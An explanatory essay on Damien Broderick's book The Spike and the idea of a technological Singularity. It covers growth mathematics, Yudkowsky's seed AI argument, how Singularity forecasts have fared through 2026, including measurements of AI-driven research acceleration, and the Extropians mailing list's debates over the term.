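# Damien Broderick's The Spike and the idea of runaway technological change

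## What did Broderick mean by the Spike?

*The Spike*, a 1997 popular science book by the Australian writer Damien Broderick, is about a time, perhaps only decades off, when technology will change so fast that nobody living before it can picture what comes after. Broderick called that event the Spike because a long graph of technical progress would run almost flat for most of history and then shoot upward. The more common name is the technological Singularity, which comes from the American mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Broderick later described his own word as just a synonym for Vinge's, but some of what he wrote about the curve commits him to much more than Vinge claimed.

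Broderick (1944–2025) published his first science fiction at twenty and worked for more than half a century as a novelist, editor, critic and science writer. SF Encyclopedia's *Broderick, Damien* lists a doctorate on the semiotics of fiction and science and several Ditmar Awards, an Australian science fiction prize. In Black Gate's obituary, *Damien Broderick, April 22, 1944* (2025), the critic Rich Horton called him an "intriguing and rather iconoclastic science writer", with a taste for the far future and the paranormal.

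The book has two editions. Reed Australia published *The Spike: Accelerating into the Unimaginable Future* in 1997. Tor published a revised edition in New York in 2001 with a new subtitle, *How Our Lives Are Being Transformed by Rapidly Advancing Technologies*.

### Vinge's Singularity

Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, told a NASA symposium that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end soon afterwards. He reasoned that an intelligence smarter than humans would speed up progress, and would create even smarter intelligences in less time. The statistician I. J. Good had described this feedback in the 1960s and called it an "intelligence explosion". Vinge used "singularity" for the point where people have to discard their old models of the world. John von Neumann had used the word decades earlier, but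 Vinge thought von Neumann was referring to ordinary technical progress, whereas for Vinge "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity".

The word "singularity" has caused trouble ever since because it also has a strict mathematical meaning. *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton, reserves the word for a quantity whose growth rate goes to infinity. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counts nine meanings in the literature. One is the prediction horizon, a date beyond which people today cannot usefully forecast, which Sandberg credits to Vinge. Another is infinite progress in finite time, of which Sandberg writes, "Few, if any, hold this to be plausible".

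A horizon for prediction and growth to infinity can easily occur without each other. Machine intelligence could improve at a constant rate and still make everyone's forecasts useless on the day it passed the human level. A quantity on its way to infinity may be perfectly predictable until the date when the formula breaks down.

### How far Broderick went beyond Vinge

Much of what Broderick wrote about the Spike requires only a horizon, a point beyond which we can't foresee the future. Broderick (2001), in *Excerpts from The Spike*, places the edge of the Singularity where "the future starts to go completely opaque", which happens once a human-level machine takes charge of its own development. He writes that the name fits partly because the event is a spike on the graph and partly because it transforms the whole of human reality. He adds that the higher anyone rises on this curve, the faster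 it climbs ahead of them. The balance of a savings account with compound interest also grows faster as it gets higher.

In July 2001, someone on the Extropians list, a mailing list about radical technology and human enhancement, complained that people had drifted from Vinge's original usage of "singularity". *What is the singularity?* (Broderick, 2001) replied with a passage from the book. In it, Vinge tells Broderick that the technological singularity "is really quite limited". He says that superhuman intelligence seems plausible in the near future, and that prediction beyond that point differs in kind from older futurism. "I don't necessarily see any vertical asymptotes," he adds, meaning dates at which a curve would reach infinity. Broderick comments that enthusiasts, himself included, are taking the idea much farther. But his next sentence is about humanity becoming "transhuman", so "farther"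 may well refer to a stranger outcome rather than a steeper curve.

Broderick had been more explicit the year before. In a paper for a symposium in 2000, he did expect an upward asymptote, formed by successive S-curves, the paths of technologies that start slowly, rise fast and level off. He took the idea of combining such curves from Vinge and, at least in 2000, added the asymptote. The book recounts a 1995 lecture in which Vinge conceded that each individual exponential trend saturates, but answered that successful technologies are usually "a superposition of saturating curves", with a new one taking over as the old one fades.

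Readers of the book could come away with either picture. Publishers Weekly's *THE SPIKE* describes the book as being about a limit on anyone's ability to envision the future. *The Spike, nanotech, and a future scenario*, a 1997 post on the Extropians list, speaks "by rough analogy" of a spike in a graph of the *rate* of change, which is different from a graph of the level of technology. If change speeds up and then slows down again, the level of technology follows one large S-curve, and the Spike is its steepest part. Broderick also quotes Dan Clemmensen, a systems expert who expected growth to turn "hyper-exponential". Clemmensen insisted that this was "not actually a mathematical singularity", though he thought progress would be so fast that the difference would hardly matter.

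The argument for the literal reading, in which the curve really goes straight up, is that machines smarter than people would develop their successors faster and faster. Whether this acceleration would make the curve vertical is a question of arithmetic.

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Let x measure technical capability, starting at 1. If x grows in proportion to its own size, then

dx/dt = kx, which gives x = e^(kt).

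With k = 0.05, x reaches about 2.7 after twenty years. It climbs more steeply every year, and there is no date at which it becomes infinite. Now let growth depend on the square of x:

dx/dt = kx², which gives x = 1/(1 − kt).

This is hyperbolic growth. The starting value, the constant and the initial pace (5 per cent a year) are the same as before, but the curve has an asymptote at t = 1/k, or twenty years.

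| Years from start | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 15 | 2.12 | 4 |
| 19 | 2.59 | 20 |
| 19.9 | 2.70 | 200 |
| 20 | 2.72 | infinite |

The exponential and the hyperbola would be hard to tell apart in real data for the first decade. But the exponential always takes 13.9 years to double, while the hyperbola doubles in ten years, then in five, then in two and a half.

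Sandberg describes a model by the roboticist Hans Moravec that turns Vinge's argument for such growth into equations. Moravec assumed that computer speed rises exponentially with the world's stock of knowledge. While a fixed number of humans do the research unaided, knowledge grows linearly and computers get exponentially faster, which is roughly Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power. If computers do the research instead, knowledge grows at a rate set by their speed, and the solution reaches infinity at a definite date, which gives the literal Spike a mathematical basis.

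The asymptote is also fragile. In Sandberg's general form, dX/dt = gX^φ, any φ above 1 produces an asymptote, and φ = 1 produces none. Closer to the border, the result depends on details nobody could measure. Multiplying the ordinary exponential growth rate by (1 + log X) gives a curve that rises extremely fast but is always finite, while multiplying it by (1 + log² X) sends the curve to infinity. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who later wrote *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), told Moravec and Vinge that he found an exponent above 1 hard to justify on theoretical grounds. Sandberg is more relaxed about the infinities, because Newton's theory of gravity has them too and physicists take them to mark the limits of the theory. On that view, an asymptote in a growth model is a sign that something outside the model will take over before the date arrives.

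### Stacking the S-curves

Broderick's version starts from the stacked S-curves. If each technology has ten times the ceiling of the one it replaces, and arrives twenty years after it, capability rises tenfold every twenty years, or about 12 per cent a year. Over a century it rises 100,000-fold. The overall curve is roughly an exponential with bumps in it, and it has no vertical asymptote, however long the supply of new technologies lasts.

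If each gap between tenfold steps is half the one before (20 years, then 10, 5, 2.5 and so on), the gaps add up to 40 years. Infinitely many steps fit in before year 40, so the curve does have an asymptote there. (A smooth line through the steps obeys Sandberg's equation with φ of about 1.3.) But this requires the gaps to become very short. The tenth lasts two weeks, and the twentieth lasts twenty minutes.

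For the curve to reach infinity on a particular date, the gaps must shrink fast enough that their total is finite. If they are twenty years divided by one, two, three, four and so on (20, 10, 6.7, 5), their total grows without limit, and the curve outruns every exponential without reaching infinity on any date. The gaps also can't have a minimum length. If designing and building the next machine always takes at least a month, growth becomes exponential again once the gaps are down to a month, though at a frightening rate.

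So Broderick would have had to show that the waits between technologies shrink fast enough for their sum to stay finite, with no minimum delay, and that the steps stay large while this happens. The excerpts from his book don't attempt this. Their main example of acceleration is the largest known prime number, which went from 79 digits in 1951 to more than two million in 1999. Broderick says the trend is speeding up and that the last jump was like doubling the number every eleven seconds. But that figure measures the prime's value, and the natural measure of the achievement is how many digits it has. By his own account, the records make a "remarkably straight line" on a logarithmic plot, which means exponential growth. Broderick is openly suspicious of this kind of evidence, though. He calls extending a curve into the future "nothing but guesswork and faith", and he gives the supposed curve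 toward the Spike a provisional 5 on a scale of bogosity from one to ten.

Other people have published sequences whose intervals shrink fast enough for the dates to converge. Gerald Hawkins proposed a formula for "mindsteps", or fundamental shifts in human thinking, in which each interval is a quarter of the previous one, so the dates converge on 2053. Sandberg notes that the formula rests on only five data points. In *Appendix L*, Bess considers Kurzweil's suggestion that progress would double in fourteen years, again in seven, "and so on", and finds that it soon becomes absurd if taken literally. If the intervals kept halving, all the doublings would fit into 28 years.

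The best relevant measurements come from cities. In *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities*, Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues (2007) compared hundreds of urban areas and found that wealth and innovation rise faster than population, with an exponent of around 1.2. For new patents in the United States the exponent was 1.27, so a city twice as large produces about 2.4 times as many. They put the exponent into a growth equation that also accounts for the resources used in upkeep. Growth follows an S-curve if the exponent is below 1, is exponential if it equals 1, and reaches an infinite population in finite time if it is above 1. Real resources run out before then, so the city has to innovate to start a new cycle of growth or else collapse. Each cycle has to come sooner than the last. With an exponent of 1.2, if each cycle starts ten times larger than the one before, each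 wait is 63 per cent as long as the previous one. If the first wait is twenty years, the whole infinite series adds up to about 54 years.

That is very nearly Broderick's stack of curves, with an exponent based on data. It is still weak support for him, because the figures compare large and small cities and are little help in predicting whether the next innovation will arrive on schedule. Bettencourt and colleagues argue that a society must innovate at an accelerating rate to keep growing, and that it may fail to do so.

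### Might the curves simply level off?

The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis thinks the whole idea rests on a mistake about S-curves. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012), he argues that natural growth is never exponential for long. It only looks exponential early on, because an S-curve and an exponential look almost the same until the S-curve has reached about 13 per cent of its height. By the time the difference is visible, only about a sevenfold rise over that level remains.

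Broderick's answer was that when one technology stops improving, profit and curiosity drive people to look for another. In the excerpts, his example is chip companies, which fund research in many directions at once, so that sooner or later one of them should find a further advance, "assuming there is one and they can find it". That proviso greatly weakens the argument, because having a motive to search doesn't guarantee that there is anything to find or make each discovery come sooner than the last. At most, the reply supports the equal-gap stack, which is exponential. Getting from there to an asymptote requires machines that do the searching, so the argument still depends on the intelligence explosion.

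Modis also has a reply to the argument about successors. He says that a cascade of S-curves sits inside a larger S-curve, which also saturates. The small curves are long and tall in the middle of the large one and become short and low toward its end, so faster product generations are a sign of exhaustion. His example is a labourer on a computer maker's loading dock who notices that the names on the boxes change three times as often as they used to, and who may conclude that the technology is about 87 per cent used up. Broderick's Spike requires ever shorter cycles, which Modis takes as proof that growth is nearly over. The size of the gains can decide between them. Tenfold gains at shrinking intervals would support Broderick, while shrinking gains would support Modis.

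Modis's envelope is most convincing where the total is obviously finite, as in his published cases, the discovery of the stable chemical elements and the building of Italy's railways. For technology as a whole, the size of the envelope is disputed, and early data give a poor estimate of it. When Modis fits one S-curve to world population from 1900 to 2009, he finds growth already slowing by the 1980s, but his fit to the past two thousand years has a ceiling of 1.75 trillion people, around the year 2700. Sandberg adds that knowledge may have no nearby limit. Physics does limit the information that a kilogram of matter a metre across can hold, but the limit, around 10^43 bits, is so high that it rules out little besides infinite growth.

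Population is also the clearest case of a real quantity that was once on course for an asymptote. Several researchers found that it had followed a hyperbola that would reach infinity at a definite date. The curve fit well until about 1970, when growth fell below it. Sandberg reports that Meyer and Vallee saw similar hyperbolic growth in power, manufacturing and typesetting, made up of smaller S-curves as Broderick imagined. They predicted that growth would shift to another course before reaching infinity, through either gentle regulation or catastrophe. A literal Spike seems unlikely on this record, though a very steep rise that ended well short of infinity would look much the same to the people living through it.

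### Was it the first book on the Singularity?

Broderick claimed to have written the first book on the subject. SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* gives the claim some support. It names *The Spike* and Ray Hammond's *The World in 2030* (2007) as the two nonfiction books on the theme, and its reading list, which also includes Kurzweil, has nothing earlier than 1997.

Broderick was not the first to write a book about machines that surpass humanity, but he seems to have been the first to devote one to the Singularity under that name, with runaway change itself as the topic. He drew on both Hans Moravec and Eric Drexler. Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988) dealt with robots that overtake their makers five years before Vinge's NASA paper. Vinge relied on Moravec for the steady trend in computer hardware, and reported that most participants at a 1992 workshop accepted Moravec's estimate that machines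 would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. Drexler, whose *Engines of Creation* (1986) made the case for building things atom by atom, also expected superhuman intelligence before long, and Vinge argued with him about whether people could keep it safely confined. According to the 1997 post on the Extropians list, whose writer was pleased to find himself quoted at length, the material Broderick added to the list's own discussions was mostly about Moravec and Drexler.

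## How was the Spike supposed to happen, and how have the forecasts fared?

Broderick set out his forecasts most compactly in *Tearing Toward the Spike*, a symposium paper from 2000 that condenses the book's last chapter. He expected technological change to approach an asymptote, and he sorted the possible futures into a tree, with four branches that have no Spike and seven routes that lead to one. By late 2026, artificial intelligence had advanced much further than the other routes. However, the earliest forecast dates had passed without a Spike, and the evidence that progress is speeding up comes almost entirely from inside AI laboratories.

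### Four futures without a Spike

The simplest way to have no Spike is a catastrophe. Nuclear war or an asteroid could end technical civilisation before the curve turned upward.

People might also survive and see little change. Broderick thought that most of us assume this from day to day, and that the twentieth century had already proved it wrong. In a milder version, change continues slowly, poor countries catch up with rich ones, and about ten billion people come to live in modest comfort.

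A third possibility is that AI reaches the human level and stalls there. Natural selection has not produced a superintelligent human in the past 100,000 years, so perhaps something about minds stops them from getting much better. Researchers might make all the easy gains up to human level and then find no way to go further, even with machines helping them.

The last branch is environmental decline, in which billions of people industrialise with dirty coal and cars and make the planet miserable to live on. Broderick's best hope for avoiding this was better technology. He thought all four branches improbable unless some demagogue exploited people's fears to force one on the world.

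### The seven routes

Broderick treated the routes as separate lines of research that would mostly speed one another up.

The classic route to the Spike is self-improving AI. Computers get more powerful until a machine thinks as well as a person, and the machine then redesigns itself. This would help every other route by supplying researchers. It could fail if fast hardware proved useless without ideas about how minds work, or if AI stalled at the human level.

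Another route is to improve human brains with implants that read from neurons and write back to them. What scientists learned about the brain this way would also help them build AI. But surgeons don't open healthy people's skulls just for an experiment, so researchers have to work with patients.

Uploading means copying a person's mind from the brain into a computer. In *Racing toward the spike*, Broderick (2004) drew on the economist Robin Hanson to describe what would follow. Copies of people would be so cheap to make that the typical copy would earn barely enough to live on, while someone who limited their copying might turn their savings into a fortune. Uploaded people could also rewrite their own code and link themselves to each other and to AIs. "This looks like a recipe for a Spike to me," Broderick wrote. But uploading may need both human-level AI and medical nanotechnology that can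 scan a brain synapse by synapse, in which case he guessed it would arrive in 2040 or 2050.

Broderick doubted what he called the garage band model, in which the Internet gives small groups better tools for thinking and programming, making them much cleverer, until one of them stumbles on AI. He saw only a very slim chance that the network would wake up by itself.

The nanotechnology route ends in a molecular assembler, a hypothetical machine that builds objects by placing atoms or molecules precisely. Broderick also called it a mint. The chip industry was supposed to drive the work because it would eventually need components made to atomic precision. Assemblers would make computing power extremely cheap, which would help AI, and could build the scanners that uploading needs. But research might get no further than tiny conventional machines, or governments might ban assemblers as too dangerous.

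Biotechnology has the advantage that cells already do precise work at the molecular scale. Genome research would lead to longer lives and eventually to enhanced people, who might be better at all other kinds of research. But biotechnology can't advance far without the enormous computing power needed to work out how proteins fold.

The seventh route is a deliberate project to build a seed AI, a program able to understand and improve its own code. The term comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist who was twenty at the time of the symposium and co-founded the Singularity Institute that year to carry out the project. The outcome is the same as on the classic route, but the builders don't wait for faster computers to make the work easy.

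### The seed AI argument

Yudkowsky's argument changed how Broderick read everybody else's dates. It runs roughly as follows.

1. A program is a text. Someone could print it out, in a great many volumes, and check each line. Nobody can do that with a brain, which grew from genes and chemical gradients.
2. A program that writes software as well as a skilled human can therefore work on its own code.
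3. Any improvement it makes to its own thinking leaves a slightly better programmer, which may spot changes that the earlier version missed.
4. The program also runs faster on faster hardware, and never needs to sleep.
5. Human-level AI is therefore a stage that such a program passes through, perhaps very quickly.

Yudkowsky had put numbers on the fourth step in *Staring into the Singularity* (1996). He assumed that computing speed doubles after every two years of research, and that machines take over the research. After the first two years the machines would work twice as fast, so the next doubling would take one year, the one after that six months, and so on. An unlimited number of doublings would fit into four years.

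Kurzweil predicted a machine far more powerful than a brain by 2029 and a full merger of humans and machines by 2099. If the seed AI argument is right, the merger should not take another seventy years, and Broderick said he couldn't see why it would.

The argument depends mostly on the third step. A slightly better programmer will set off an explosion only if the next improvement isn't much harder to find than the last one. In the scenario where AI stalls at human level, the next improvement is much harder to find. Broderick had no evidence to show which outcome was more likely, so he had less reason to dismiss the stall than he supposed.

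The first step has held up poorly. A modern language model's abilities are in billions of numerical weights produced by training, and reading them line by line explains very little. A model can rewrite the training code, which is short and legible, but the change brings no benefit until somebody trains a new model, which takes a great deal of computing power and often months. The feedback that Yudkowsky described can still happen, but it depends on a laboratory to train each new model.

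### The dates

| Forecaster | Event | Date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peter Cochrane, British Telecom | Human-level machines | 2016 | Missed |
| Ray Kurzweil | Cheap computers match the brain's capacity | 2019 | Missed |
| Ralph Merkle, nanotechnologist | Molecular assemblers | 2020 at latest | Missed |
| Vernor Vinge | Singularity | About 2020 | Missed |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Singularity | 2005 to 2020 | Missed |
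| Ray Kurzweil | Machines widely accepted as conscious | 2029 | Not yet due |
| Hans Moravec | Humanlike competence in cheap computers | 2039 | Not yet due |
| Ray Kurzweil | Humans and machines merge | 2099 | Not yet due |
| Damien Broderick | The curve is visibly rising | 2010 to 2020 | Arguable |
| Damien Broderick | Everything self-evident is in question | 2030, or 2050 at latest | Not yet due |

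Two of the misses in the table are less clear than they look. Vinge's NASA paper gave a range and said he would be surprised by a date after 2030, so his forecast still has a few years to run. Kurzweil put the brain at 20 million billion calculations a second. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a $2,000 graphics card from 2025, reaches about a sixth of that by the company's most generous measure. Kurzweil also expected people to be claiming by 2019 that machines had passed the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. In 2025, Jones and Bergen's *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* reported that judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time.

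Yudkowsky's range was the boldest and failed most clearly. He assumed that a small team with the right design could bring about the Spike on the computers then available. The systems that did arrive needed far more hardware than anyone had in 2005, which counts in favour of Moravec, who worked from hardware trends and named a late date.

Broderick's own near-term forecast is hard to judge because he never said what a visible rise would look like. Specialists could see one from 2012, when neural networks began to beat older methods at recognising images. Most other people noticed when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, slightly later than he had forecast.

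### AI took the lead

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) is one of the closest things to a direct test of the seed AI argument, because it measures how much of an AI laboratory's research AI can do. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures. Agents (AI systems that carry out a job on their own) succeeded without help on 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23 per cent in March. The rate for tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13 to 35 per cent. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they handed over, so part of the rise could come from better delegation.

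Success rates varied widely around the average. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of the jobs that involved watching a training run for problems, and at 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. Yudkowsky and Broderick both wrote as if human level were a single threshold that a machine would cross on a particular day. These agents crossed it for some kinds of work long before others, so nobody can name the day the explosion should have begun.

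OpenAI's interviews with its researchers are more suggestive than the success rates. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), staff credited humans with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for training GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. This is a small instance of the third step, in which an AI helps devise a better one. The researchers also complained about the agents' judgment.

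Mathematics shows how far AI has come in fields where answers can be checked. On 6 October OpenAI released results from an internal model, with formal versions of many of the proofs. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson discusses algorithms OpenAI published that day that multiply whole numbers in very slightly fewer than n log n steps. Experts had widely believed this was impossible. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others.

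### What became of the other routes

Brain implants work, but they are used to treat patients. Neuralink said in September 2025 that twelve people had its device. In *Inner speech in motor cortex*, Kunz and colleagues (2025) decoded sentences that people with severe paralysis only imagined saying, with up to 74 per cent accuracy. This restores a lost ability, which is a long way from making a healthy person cleverer.

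Uploading is much farther off. The MICrONS consortium (2025) published a wiring map of one cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, with about 200,000 cells and 523 million synapses. A human brain is more than a million times larger than that sample, and even a complete wiring map would not be a running mind. Broderick guessed 2040 or 2050 on the assumption that AI and nanotechnology would both be mature by then, but only AI looks likely to be.

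Nobody has publicly shown a working molecular assembler. Merkle reasoned that chip-makers would have to learn to place single atoms to keep improving their products. They found it cheaper to print ever finer patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, so the industry that was meant to pay for assemblers never needed them.

Biotechnology has done better, with much help from AI. Broderick expected a giant IBM supercomputer to work on protein folding, but the breakthrough in predicting the shapes of proteins came in 2020 from AlphaFold, a neural network. In 2025, doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby with a gene-editing therapy that they and their colleagues had designed for that child in about six months. A biological Spike would need complete control of the genome, which isn't close.

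The Internet helped by supplying most of the text that language models learned from, a role that has little to do with garage bands. Yudkowsky gave up the deliberate project he had proposed, though commercial laboratories are now attempting it. His institute turned to the problem of making such machines safe, and in 2025 he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

### Is the rate of change itself rising?

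AI could lead the other routes and still improve at a steady pace. The best evidence of acceleration comes from an outside evaluator, METR, in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen people and studied its internal data. On an index that combines many benchmarks, Anthropic's models had improved since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. For models from all developers, the figure was 1.4.

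METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If so, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. The guess is hard for others to check because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative.

If the pace of progress doubles once and then holds steady, the result is a steeper line, not an explosion. Yudkowsky's series requires the pace to keep doubling, each time sooner than before. METR compared two periods, which is enough to detect a change in speed but not to show whether the speed will keep rising.

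Simple arithmetic suggests why the effect is still modest. The Rundown AI reports that Anthropic estimated its model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August. If that work took no time and people did the rest at their usual pace, one task after another, the whole job would take 74 per cent as long, so research would go about 1.35 times as fast.

| Share of the work that takes no time | Speed of research |
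|---|---|
| 26% | 1.35 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

Real research is messier, because AI also helps with tasks that people lead, and experiments take computing time whether people or AI design them. But the table shows that most of the gain comes at the end, when people have almost nothing left to do. We'd expect a long stretch of mild acceleration before an explosion, but we'd also expect one if the last tenth of the work can never be automated, so we can't tell from the 2026 figures which is happening.

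Outside the laboratories there is little sign of a Spike. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's model of the American economy and found that the data-centre boom had raised GDP by only about 0.3 per cent, because most of the equipment is imported. Including the accompanying stock market gains brings the total to 0.6 per cent. These figures cover the effects of spending on AI. Furman thinks gains from using it have also begun, but calls the signs "debatable and not large". Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) at the Federal Reserve reach a similar view in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, and think the recent pickup in productivity has older causes.

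### Will people use what they can build?

The Australian philosopher and critic Russell Blackford objected that a feasible technology can still go unused. Concorde, for example, carried passengers faster than sound for 27 years, but no successor was waiting when it retired in 2003. If the machines leading to the Spike aren't profitable, or if people don't want them, technological progress may stop well short of any technical limit.

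Broderick's general answer to such doubts was again that profit and curiosity would drive development, and that only determined political opposition could stop it. He has been right about investment so far. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, reports that the capital spending of five technology companies rose from about $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025, with over $800 billion projected for 2026. The planned American construction would be larger, relative to the economy, than the railway boom. It would also cost the five companies more than their operations bring in, so they have to borrow, and lenders will eventually want evidence of customer demand.

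Adoption gives Blackford more support. Carollo and colleagues find that the use of AI is growing rapidly, but most firms use it lightly or not at all. The AI laboratories are an exception. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson measured researchers' use of coding agents by what it would cost at OpenAI's public prices. By October, the median researcher's use came to $2,400 a day. Another year of monthly doubling would take that to nearly $10 million a day, so the growth has to slow soon.

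This split matters for the Spike because a few laboratories that use AI heavily to build better AI would be enough for an intelligence explosion, even if most firms adopted nothing. Blackford's objection is weakest in those laboratories, though it would apply if the developers chose to hold back. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hopes the industry will slow down and has called for mandatory safety rules.

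Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan make a broader version of Blackford's point in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but to transform society only as fast as people and organisations can change. AI may well speed up drug discovery, for instance, but clinical trials still take years. They don't regard such delays as fixed, and want to know how trials could be made faster. They reject the view that a superintelligence would remove all these obstacles, which is roughly what Broderick expected of the Spike.

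The economic figures for 2026 fit Kapoor and colleagues' account better than his. Their account is less persuasive for AI laboratories, where the same people build the tools, use them and decide how the work gets done. For laboratories, they argue instead that AI is improving much faster at tasks with checkable answers than at open-ended ones. When they had leading agents carry out open-ended AI research and write it up, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers. If agents keep failing at the open-ended part of research, people will still have to do it, and research can't go much faster than they do.

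## How did the Extropians list respond to the Spike?

The Extropians list was both a source for *The Spike* and part of its audience. Members had been arguing about the Singularity since 1996, and according to Clemmensen (1997), Broderick made their argument the core of his book. The index lists most of the participants. Their first reactions were friendly, but they disagreed with Broderick about what his term meant, and some kept using it in a sense he had never intended.

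### A shorter word

Broderick offered the term "the Spike" to the list on 1 December 1996, about halfway through writing the book. Yudkowsky had just remarked that a snappy name and a simple definition help an idea to spread. In *Re: Extropian Form Letter*, Broderick (1996) answered that "the Spike" was shorter than Vinge's "Singularity" and easier for people who weren't physicists or mathematicians. He and his publisher hoped for a huge readership, so he thought the term might catch on.

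Vinge's term, the Singularity, remained the usual one. After the American edition came out, Broderick (2001), in *what they're saying about THE SPIKE*, shared an Amazon review by a reader in Berkeley, who called the book "virtually unreadable". The reader complained, among other things, that Broderick kept making up new names for things that already had them, including the Singularity.

### Yudkowsky's review

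Yudkowsky's *Review of "The Spike"* (1997) reached the list in August, when he still couldn't find the book on sale in the United States. He called the book fine but wrong, and said that "wrong, but interesting and informative" was the most anyone could hope for when writing about the future. The book had taught him several new things, and he particularly liked how it separated different meanings of the Singularity.

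Some of Yudkowsky's objections were about how he came across. Broderick had written that he was horrified by Yudkowsky's suggestion of tinkering with children's brains. Yudkowsky stopped reading and spent a frantic day writing an essay on the ethics of the idea. He wished that Broderick had quoted his technical reasoning as well as his dramatic conclusions, though he admitted that forty pages could not fit into six. He also found Broderick too judgemental and biased towards a middle road between socialism and capitalism, and thought that selective quotation had made his own views look a little socialist. Sandberg (1997) was undecided about altering children, but expected the question to recur. He had read that pregnant rats given extra choline, a nutrient, have young that do better on tests of spatial memory, and he wondered whether human mothers should take it before anybody knew its full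 effects.

Yudkowsky also disliked the book's tone. He thought Broderick was pretending to be shocked, in the manner of Ed Regis, a science writer who had harped on the hubris of such ideas. Broderick (1997), in *Re: The Spike*, admitted borrowing the "faux-shocked tone" and said it was for readers who were new to the subject. He had just told a radio interviewer in Perth that the next fifty years would remake the economy, the body and the brain, and she had asked what people would be wearing in 2050. Yudkowsky (2001) returned to the point four years later, when the list was discussing another review. He wrote that the right response to the Singularity was awe, and that "wow" was for things that are "really cool but fundamentally harmless".

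Yudkowsky's most important complaint was that Broderick was still trying to describe life after the Singularity in human terms. He thought this was a huge waste of time, because nobody could get the answer right and because people could leave the question to their future selves and work on how to get there. He conceded that he was disagreeing with the premise of the whole book.

This view assumes that the outcome will be the same however we get there. But if the outcome depends on how people build the first superhuman machine, they need some idea of the possible outcomes before they can choose a method. Yudkowsky himself later adopted a similar position. Mindplex's *An extropian festival*, which introduces a recent debate between him and other veterans of the list, notes that he used to be an evangelist for superintelligence and then radically changed his mind. The title of his 2025 book,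 *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a very confident forecast about life after the Singularity.

The Australian press took less interest in the book than the list did. Broderick (1997) told the list in *THE SPIKE reviewed* that by November 1997 he had given many good radio interviews, but surprisingly few newspapers or magazines had reviewed the book. He called two of the reviews "venomous and patronising", including one by a former chairman of the Commission for the Future, a government-backed think tank. A former politician had just written a kinder review in the *Age*, a Melbourne newspaper. This is Broderick's own account, and he had already published sarcastic replies to the hostile reviewers.

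### Spike or swell

Members of the list used "spike" to name one side of a dispute about the speed of technological change. In a May 1998 thread called *Hyper-AI's vs Transhumans*, Clemmensen (1998) described the two positions, identifying his own as the "spike" and Sandberg's as the "swell."

| | Spike | Swell |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | One person, or a few at most | Much of the research community, or all of society |
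| How long it takes | Days or weeks | Perhaps a decade |
| Superintelligences afterwards | One | Probably many |

Both men expected people working closely with computers to become more intelligent. Clemmensen thought the first big improvement would make its users clever enough to find the next one quickly, and so on. He had predicted in May 1996 that all this would happen within ten years.

Sandberg (1998) expected the process to run into bottlenecks. A system that helped people design software might improve quickly until its user interface held it back, and interface specialists would then have to make the next advance. He compared the problem to making a car. No one person can build one from scratch, because that takes skills such as mining, metalworking, electronics and chemistry, but in an industrial economy thousands of people hold the knowledge between them. Superintelligence might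 likewise need whole communities of researchers trying different solutions. They would have to wait for hardware, recover from expensive mistakes and sleep for a third of their lives. He therefore expected the transition to last at least a few years, even if it looked sudden from a distance.

Clemmensen thought the disagreement was about whether one improvement would rapidly lead to another. Sandberg agreed, and added that a spike requires a gain in general intelligence, whereas most aids to thinking improve particular skills. Clemmensen granted that the historical evidence supported the swell, since movable type, the computer and the graphical interface had all made people more capable without setting off a spike. But he replied that a spike can happen only once, so its absence from history proves nothing. That is a fair point, but it means the case for a spike rests entirely on theory.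 The uneven abilities of AI agents in 2026 look more like Sandberg's bottlenecks than like one general leap.

Broderick was unhappy to find his word attached to one side of the debate. In *Spike or Swell*, Broderick (1998) explained that he had only wanted a quick, memorable synonym for Vinge's Singularity. He thought the key idea was that exponential change creates a horizon beyond which nobody can usefully speculate. He didn't expect the break to come overnight or even within a year. "Like all horizons, the Spike will recede as we approach it," he wrote, adding that nobody could tell from a distance whether it was swelling or jutting straight up.

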